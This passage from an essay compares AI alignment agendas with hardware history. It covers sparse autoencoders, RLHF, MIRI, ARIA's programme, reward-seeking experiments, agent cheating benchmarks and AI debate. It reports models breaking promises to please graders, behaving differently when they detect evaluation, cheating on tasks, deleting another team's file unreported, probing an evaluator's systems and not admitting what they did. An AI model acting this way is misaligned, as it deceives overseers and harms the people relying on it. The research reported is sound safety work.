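In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from using SAEs to detect harmful requests. They expected SAEs to do well on examples unlike those used in training, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 examples in the final test used other jailbreaks and other kinds of innocent requests that looked harmful.

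The researchers measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features fit it but did worse than the probe on the new disguises, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

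This was partly because the SAEs lost information. When the team fitted a linear probe to an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUROC on unfamiliar examples fell by 0.048. If it started at 0.999, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to one in 20. The team could not tell how much of the remaining problem came from the SAEs and how much from the concept of "harmful intent", which may be a mixture of too many things for a small set of features to capture.

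In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add anything to existing methods. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they used one set of data to choose the best of five standard methods and another to measure its performance. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but average performance on the second set of data was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

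They also tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help, with as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, or up to half the labels flipped at random. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly fooled them at first, and that the gains disappeared once they worked hard on the baseline, the standard method used for comparison. Hermenegildo had wanted similarly demanding comparisons from ICOT, arguing that a parallel machine should have to beat sequential systems of similar cost.

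*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. Steering means making the model bring a chosen concept into its answers. An AI judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scored 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating made the overall score zero, so a method could not win by making the model just repeat a phrase such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

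The table shows averages over both models. A dash means that the method does not apply to the task.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
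| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature instead, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But an SAE that needs labelled examples has lost its main advantage over a probe, and counting words in the text did just as well. That result also suggests that the detection test was fairly easy, because an AI model had written the examples and its word choice revealed much of the answer.

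The difference in steering was much larger. Prompting averaged 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored about 0.16 and 0.17. Prompting's greater improvement with model size is consistent with the bitter lesson, but the comparison covers only two models, and LoRA fine-tuning did slightly worse on the larger one.

Two of the simple methods, prompting and the difference between average activations, beat SAEs at both detection and steering. The linear probe was good at detection but even worse than SAEs at steering. The simple methods also cost Wu and colleagues less than one cent per concept, for 144 examples at less than $0.00006 each.

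The way sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost to linear probes looks more like the way Lisp machines lost to cheap standard computers, which did the work most customers wanted. It fits the bitter lesson less well, because SAEs learn from unlabelled data, contain no hand-written concepts, and can use a great deal of computation, while a linear probe relies on people to decide what to look for and to label examples.

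### What researchers did next with SAEs

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several. They stressed that their own experiment alone would not have justified the change. Other groups had also reported failures, and the team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods.

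Late in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the same Google DeepMind team announced a broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems on which researchers can measure progress. The team now recommends trying prompting, probing and other simple methods first, and designing a new method only after these have failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested, where simple steering of activations had worked better than more complex methods.

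*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach selects research by the wrong criterion. Methods that aim at understanding have drawbacks that other methods don't, and if they have to beat those other methods anyway, the work that scores well will survive whether or not it explains anything. This objection is fair, since a probe for harmful intent reveals nothing about the model's other concepts. But a method that claims to provide understanding still needs some outside check, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare its results with. Smith and colleagues argued that real progress in understanding ought to make something new possible today.

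Peng and colleagues think the disagreement comes from mixing two tasks. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already named. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, for example when looking for what makes people click on a headline. A linear probe can't do that search because someone has to label examples of the concept first.

Smith and colleagues saw this use of SAEs in their own project. One feature that separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before running its comparison, so the SAEs had also helped the linear probe that outperformed them. A simpler method can do some of this work too, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

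Results from 2026 are mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. In several subject areas, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but fell short of prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each area, so their results show that SAEs contain some features that are good for steering, but not that SAEs contain one for every concept a user might want. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were all known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

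Simple methods have therefore overtaken SAEs at detecting and steering known concepts, but not clearly at finding unknown ones. Even there, an SAE that misses most features would be an unreliable way to look for a danger nobody has thought of.

### Splitting tasks into checkable parts

Other researchers wanted to make a model's work easier to check by dividing it into small pieces. Someone who has not read a novel cannot judge a summary of it, but they can check a summary of a single page against that page. If a large task can be divided this way, people might be able to supervise a system on work they could never check as a whole.

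Ought, a non-profit research group, tested this idea with people before language models were good enough. Each participant worked on a small part of a problem without seeing the rest. In 2021 OpenAI applied the idea to a version of GPT-3 in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The model summarised short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left.

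Suppose a book has 100,000 words and each step reduces 1,000 words to 100. The first round produces 100 summaries totaling 10,000 words, the second reduces these to ten summaries totaling 1,000 words, and the third produces the final 100 words. That makes 111 small tasks, and a person can check any of them by reading 1,000 words. OpenAI asked people who had read the books to rate the final summaries out of seven. The best model's summaries received a six, about the average for human-written summaries, only 5% of the time. Many of them read like lists of events.

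GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so OpenAI would have had to split the books anyway. In 2023 Anthropic's Claude could process 100,000 tokens, and in 2024 Google announced a version of Gemini that could process a million, enough for several novels. A developer who wants a summary can now give the model the whole book.

Something similar happened with reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. One judge learned from people's ratings of every step, and the other learned only from whether the final answer was right. When each had to pick the best of 1,860 attempts at a problem, the judge trained on steps was still ahead, choosing a correct solution for 78% of the problems compared with 72% for the other.

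In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 models. To train the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required format, and let the model work out its own way of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that steps were hard to define and judge, and that the model learned to exploit the system that judged them.

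General methods won at producing summaries and solutions, but the original job also included helping people check them. Someone who receives a summary of a whole book from a long-context model still has to read the book or trust the model. Rewarding final answers also requires answers that somebody can check, whereas Ought had been most interested in questions whose answers nobody could check. Ought did show in 2023 that splitting tasks into parts could also improve accuracy, raising a language model's from 25% to 65% on questions about the placebo used in a medical trial. That result came from the models of the time and does not show how much splitting would help a current one. By then Ought had put most of its effort into Elicit, a research assistant that became a separate company the same year.

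### MIRI's mathematics

Researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, started further from existing AI systems. They wanted a mathematical account of how a reasoner with limited computing power should think and act, hoping that people could later build AI on principles they understood.

MIRI's best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), concerns uncertainty about facts that are settled by logic. The trillionth digit of π either is 7 or is not, so standard probability theory gives "the digit is 7" a probability of one or zero, but someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%. MIRI's method treats such probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. The prices are reasonable if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. MIRI proved that a computer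 program can produce such prices, but the program is far too slow to use.

In 2017 MIRI began a second, mostly private line of research into new ways to build AI systems that would be easier to understand than neural networks. It gave up on this work in December 2020. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote that the push had largely failed, in that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His statement did not cover MIRI's older mathematical research, which continued on a smaller scale.

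In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its mathematical team left later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

Deep learning overtook MIRI's research in one respect, because companies built capable AI systems without any theory of how an ideal reasoner should work. But MIRI wanted the theory in order to make such systems safe, and the companies' success does not provide it. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares accepts that the field's leaders have taken the bitter lesson to heart. He concludes that the fastest way to build more powerful AI will probably reveal little about how it works, and that without a science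 of artificial minds the prospects for alignment are "quite dim".

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* draws the opposite conclusion and is sceptical of mathematical approaches, including the more recent work of Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. It extrapolates from how researchers made AI capable. Making AI safe could be similar, but researchers can quickly tell whether a trick has improved a test score, while they might not notice a mistake in alignment until much later.

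MIRI and Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense, both relied on a few experts doing slow work by hand. Learning systems took over Cyc's job of answering questions that need common sense, but nothing took over MIRI's job. MIRI's case is closer to what would have happened to Lisp machines even if they had stayed fast, because AI researchers moved to neural networks and had little use for them. MIRI's leaders estimate that it ran out of time on a problem they still consider unsolved.

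### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on another mathematical approach. David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, designed the programme, called Safeguarded AI, to make AI prove that its work was safe. With a system for controlling a power grid, the process might go like this:

1. Experts and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are uncertain about.
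2. They state what counts as safe, for example by setting an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system designs a controller, together with a proof that the controller stays within the limit in the model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof. The operator uses the controller only if it passes.

People have to trust the model of the grid and the definition of safety, but not the AI system that designed the controller.

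ARIA originally divided the programme into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning team would develop specialised AI systems good at using the mathematical tools. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare, followed by a single award of £18 million, or about 30% of the programme's budget. The winner would have worked throughout 2026 and 2027, according to the *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call*.

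ARIA dropped the £18 million award shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the special team was supposed to develop. He had told colleagues that ARIA would probably select no team, and one of them suggested stopping immediately.

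A team starting in 2026 would have had to compete with the general models of 2027, so a modest lead over the models of 2025 would have been worthless. Lisp machine makers faced the same calculation. But ARIA acted on a forecast, and nobody tested a specialised system against a general one. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the SAE experiments that a general method works better, but it shows that the programme's own designer expected it to.

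ARIA changed its plans again in 2026. It cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, and moved its applications towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the earlier projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chatbot. They assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models, an assumption ARIA says events had disproved. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

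In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement to require this kind of proof had become less likely. The original plan was to reduce the risks of advanced AI by persuading governments and companies to put it behind mathematical checks. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. ARIA lost hope that people would soon agree to require the checks, but general machine learning did not make them unnecessary.

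If anything, general models have made the remaining work more useful. Ammann argues that AI agents write software much faster than people can verify it. The £18 million now funds tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. Engineers had already shown that verified software could resist determined attackers, but the work of proving a program correct grew too quickly with its size. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models with the tools, because a model can sometimes cheat by writing code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

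The change resembles ICOT's move from PIMs to KLIC, which kept the language but ran it on ordinary computers. ICOT moved after spending ten years on special machines, whereas ARIA stopped before it had funded the main specialised system. ARIA now invites applications for cybersecurity work on a rolling basis, according to its *Funded projects* page.

### Human feedback and Constitutional AI

Some methods that safety researchers developed did become part of standard machine learning. The most important is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It addresses the problem that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it:

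1. A person looks at two of the system's outputs and chooses the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts these choices. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)). A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
3. The original system practises and adjusts itself to earn higher scores.

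Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version of learning goals from people's preferences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Earlier researchers had also learned goals this way, but this group made the method work with deep networks. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. They pursued the method partly because a badly written goal could lead a powerful system to do something nobody wanted.

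OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The alignment method had improved instruction-following more than a 135-fold increase in size did. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year, and other companies soon trained their chatbots in similar ways.

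Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced many of the human judgements with a short list of written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and revises it, and developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers train the reward model on these comparisons instead of human judgements about harm. Anthropic still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful. It trained Claude with this method, and other companies now commonly use feedback from AI models in training.

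Companies wanted these methods for ordinary commercial reasons, an advantage that SAEs and MIRI's mathematics lacked. A model that follows instructions is a better product. The methods also worked with the networks developers were already training, and better language models could provide better feedback. Garbage collection techniques from Lisp machines similarly carried over to ordinary computers.

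Their success also affects how to read the SAE results. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions, partly with human feedback. Prompting, the strongest baseline, was therefore partly a product of alignment research. Peng and colleagues cite this kind of training to explain why prompting did so well, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it makes the comparison with SAEs seem unfair.

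## Does general training and scale do the job those alignment approaches were meant to do?

### Timing a program and testing a model

Ordinary training of ever larger models may provide most of what the special alignment methods were meant to provide, but this is harder to check than the speed of a workstation. A Sun and a Symbolics machine could be compared by timing them, because both gave the same answers. Even a Prolog system tuned to inflate its score on the naive reverse benchmark still reversed the list correctly.

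An AI system can get a good score for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program learned to run to the right. This earned the same score as going after the coin, so the mistake showed only when the researchers moved the coin.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research describe a version of this problem that is harder to detect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). During training, a grader, usually an automated process, scores a language model's outputs. The model may learn to aim for whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one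 that does what they intend. The two models behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or is absent, which is when people most need the model to behave well.

### Do safety scores rise with general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety tests simply measure a model's capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models. This score captured 71% of the variation in the test scores.

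They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety. In every test a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
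|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |

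Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues worry that a company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. But we would also expect high correlations if scale were doing part of the job. If bigger models get better at recognising right and wrong without special help, researchers can work on something else.

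The more capable models did worse on the last two tests, which are closer to what alignment researchers worry about. The trend in sycophancy was almost as strong among base models, which have had no training as chatbots, so chatbot training cannot be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues suggest that the first kind of ethics test measures knowledge and the second measures how a model tends to behave, though they warn against trusting this distinction without measuring each new test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be quite different now that developers train against sycophancy.

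### Does a model that understands human values act on them?

Researchers were already arguing about the gap between moral knowledge and behaviour. In 2007 MIRI's Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing up the building. A short description of a wish leaves out most of what the person cares about, and writing all of it down seemed hopeless.

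Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had largely overcome the difficulty of specifying human values. It could judge the outcome of a plan described to it about as well as most people could, and developers could use those judgements to train or restrict another system. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers had overestimated the difficulty and should become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that a model with this knowledge would act on it.

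Yudkowsky and others replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand what people value, and thought the hard part was getting it to pursue those things. Soares has made the same point about GPT-4's answers to moral dilemmas, which show that the model can predict what people would say or want to hear but reveal little about what it would pursue itself.

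Barnett seems right that a usable judge of outcomes is worth having, even if the judge isn't itself motivated to do good. Constitutional AI already relies on such a judge. But the judge has to stay reliable while another system learns to get high ratings from it, which is harder than answering questions about burning buildings. The results for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI fit MIRI's reply, because knowledge improved with capability while behaviour in the games did not. They are weak evidence about motives, though, since a model might behave differently in a game than it would elsewhere.

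### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues found a more direct way to test what a model is aiming for. In their best-known example, a model has promised a supervisor something and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers generate many artificial documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences.
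2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, so that the copies come to hold opposite beliefs.
3. They give both copies the same task and count how often each one breaks its promise.

A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would follow the leadership in both cases. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models notice such a contrast and treat it as a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one case and submitted the code it thought the user would prefer.

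The team applied the method to saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

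So the later model was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted, and it often stated the choice in its written reasoning. The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as whether to put text in double quotes. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict.

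This is the clearest evidence here against leaving alignment to general training alone. More training made the model more capable, but it also made the model's honesty depend more on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. However, these checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The documents also had side effects. At the earlier checkpoint, both versions broke fewer promises than the unmodified model, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty.

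If a model takes fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, after safety training, it may be less inclined to take them, or it may have become better at recognising tests and showing graders what they like to see. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained models against covert actions. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

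The same awareness could cause trouble after release. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data, concludes that the company probably keeps no logs, and misbehaves because it thinks nobody is watching.

### Why some companies' models cheat more

Cheating is easier to measure than motives. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using tools, may cheat by finding a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, to report how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

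| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2 and 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, though all three companies train large models with enormous amounts of computation. What each company rewards in training probably matters a great deal, because we would expect much smaller differences if scale alone stopped models from cheating. The differences within companies are also large. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but scale and training may both have changed between those versions.

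The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models attempted to cheat, and cheating showed no clear trend with capability. AISI inferred that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

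Outsiders cannot separate the effects of scale and training properly, because the companies don't publish enough about either. There are also several reasons not to take the ranking too literally:

- The samples are small. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This could change the order of the best models, though it could hardly explain Grok's score.
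- The order depends on the test. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), in *最新安全评估报告* (roughly, "Latest safety assessment report"), gives AISI's rates as 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for two from Anthropic. In Gray Swan's tests of newer models, OpenAI's did better.
- A low rate may not last on harder tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find.
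- The test environment affects the rate too. When Thaman closed some of the loopholes, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, would matter to a company that uses many agents, because we would expect cheating in about ten of every 1,200 runs. The company could not reliably identify those runs by asking the agents afterwards, since the models AISI questioned did not always admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

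### Training on good behaviour with equal computation

A better way to isolate the effect of training is to start two copies of a model from the same point, give them equal amounts of computation and change only the data. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this by mixing a small number of conversations into otherwise standard training. Each conversation tested a trait such as truthfulness, openness to correction or concern for human welfare, often under pressure. In one, the model had to acknowledge uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion.

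The resulting model did better than the ordinarily trained copy on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. When the special conversations covered only health, the model also improved on alignment tests unrelated to health. It was also harder to push into bad behaviour, since prompts to adopt a harmful persona lowered its scores less than the other copy's. Prompts asking for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both.

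This result favors general methods, because the researchers used the same reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, and the benefits extended to areas they had not trained on. Computation was equal, so scale cannot explain the result. But people still had to decide which traits to reward and write tests for them, so the result does not support the idea that capability will bring alignment without separate work. A later experiment, in which the trained model resisted harmful fine-tuning, is less convincing because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

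A reward-seeking model might also have improved on many of these benchmarks, because it would have learned that graders like honesty. The persona prompts partly address this, but fine-tuning the trained model on Højmark and colleagues' documents would be more informative. If the model kept its promises even when it believed the grader wanted it to break them, that would be much stronger evidence that training had changed its aims.

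### Two conclusions from the bitter lesson

People who accept the bitter lesson disagree about what it means for safety. *The Sweet Lesson* takes the hopeful view that safety methods should also improve with computation. One example is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so more time to reason should make it safer. Another is a proposal by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio for a separate system that estimates the risk of catastrophe more accurately the longer it runs.

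On this view, theorists should work out what a method would do with unlimited computation and whether that would be safe. Experimenters should check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions, for instance whether training has settled on the solution the theory predicts. MIRI started from an ideal reasoner, whereas *The Sweet Lesson* starts from methods that companies already use and asks where they lead. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems that scale does not already solve, and *The Sweet Lesson* adds that scale should help with the solutions.

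Whether more computation helps depends on how it is used, though. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. If developers use more computation to keep training a model against a fixed reward model, the predicted reward keeps rising, but the quality people actually wanted eventually falls. If they use it to build a larger reward model, the gap between predicted reward and actual quality grows more slowly.

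Soares, who thinks that scaling makes AI powerful without helping people understand it, is gloomier and sees three obstacles. First, research that helps people direct an AI usually also helps them make it more capable, and he expects the gains in capability to come first. Second, governments will struggle to tell real solutions from superficial ones when nobody has a good theory of how these systems work. Third, even a good theory would have to succeed the first time it mattered. Soares compares this with testing a future dictator by making him pretend dictator of a town. The man might behave well while the townspeople can still overpower him, but that is weak evidence of what he will do with an army.

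The commercial success of human feedback supports the first of these claims. The correlations in *Safetywashing* support the second, since a higher score on a supposed safety test may come from a more capable model. But Højmark and colleagues detected reward-seeking without understanding how o3 worked inside, so researchers can draw some useful distinctions without a science of artificial minds. Their method can only test conflicts that researchers think of, and it still tests a model in a laboratory, so it does little to answer Soares's point about the dictator. That point applies equally to the experimental checks that *The Sweet Lesson* relies on.

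### Questions for judging a research agenda

The hardware history suggests four questions to ask about any alignment agenda:

- Does it beat the simplest method that does the same job?
- How long would its advantage last as general models improve?
- Do its results carry over to new models?
- Does it work better with more computation?

Debate between AI models is a good test case because it is meant for problems that people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning. Supporters hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to expose.

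Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to check only one:

1. Each debater states a total for the first 512 receipts and another for the last 512. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half.
2. They take a half on which they disagree, divide it again and state new totals.
3. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt. The judge looks at it and declares the debater who described it correctly the winner.

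An honest debater can always win this game, and doubling the number of receipts adds only one round. Irving and colleagues proved much more generally that a judge limited to quick checks can settle every problem in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE includes any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think it is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers have short proofs, which the same judge can settle with one adviser.

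In an early experiment, a program acting as judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

Later experiments used language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help and 76% with a debate, while human judges went from 60% to 88%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This made the judges more accurate, as supporters of debate would hope.

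Whether debate beats the baseline depends on why the judge needs help. In that experiment, the judge knew less only because the researchers had withheld the story, which a model with a long context could have read. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, therefore also tried tasks in which the judge saw the same material but was a weaker model. Debate consistently did better than a single adviser assigned to argue for a random answer. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden. The mixed results are more relevant here because a person supervising a very capable AI is closer to a judge who has the information but lacks the ability.

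The questions in these experiments came from tests such as QuALITY, on which scores rise steeply with general capability, so a high score with debate would by itself be little evidence that debate helped. Both teams therefore compared judges with and without a debate.

It is harder to say how long an advantage would last. The break-even formula for special chips assumed that the chip stays the same while its competitors improve, but debaters improve whenever the underlying models do. Debate would become unnecessary if ordinary training made models so reliably honest that one adviser was enough, but more valuable if models became more capable than their human judges and were still willing to mislead them. The evidence on reward-seeking makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

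Debate should carry over to new models fairly easily, much as KLIC let ICOT's programs run on each new workstation. Debate needs only models that can argue in words, whereas researchers have to train new sparse autoencoders for each model. The findings about debate may carry over less well. More persuasive debaters helped the judges in 2024, but a much more capable model might find misleading arguments that neither its opponent nor the judge could expose.

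That danger also limits how much debate can improve with more computation. In the receipts example, the honest debater knows every subtotal and can always find the error. In a real dispute, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, and an honest opponent might know that the conclusion was wrong but not which step was at fault. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and more rounds of debate do not help if nobody can find the flaw.

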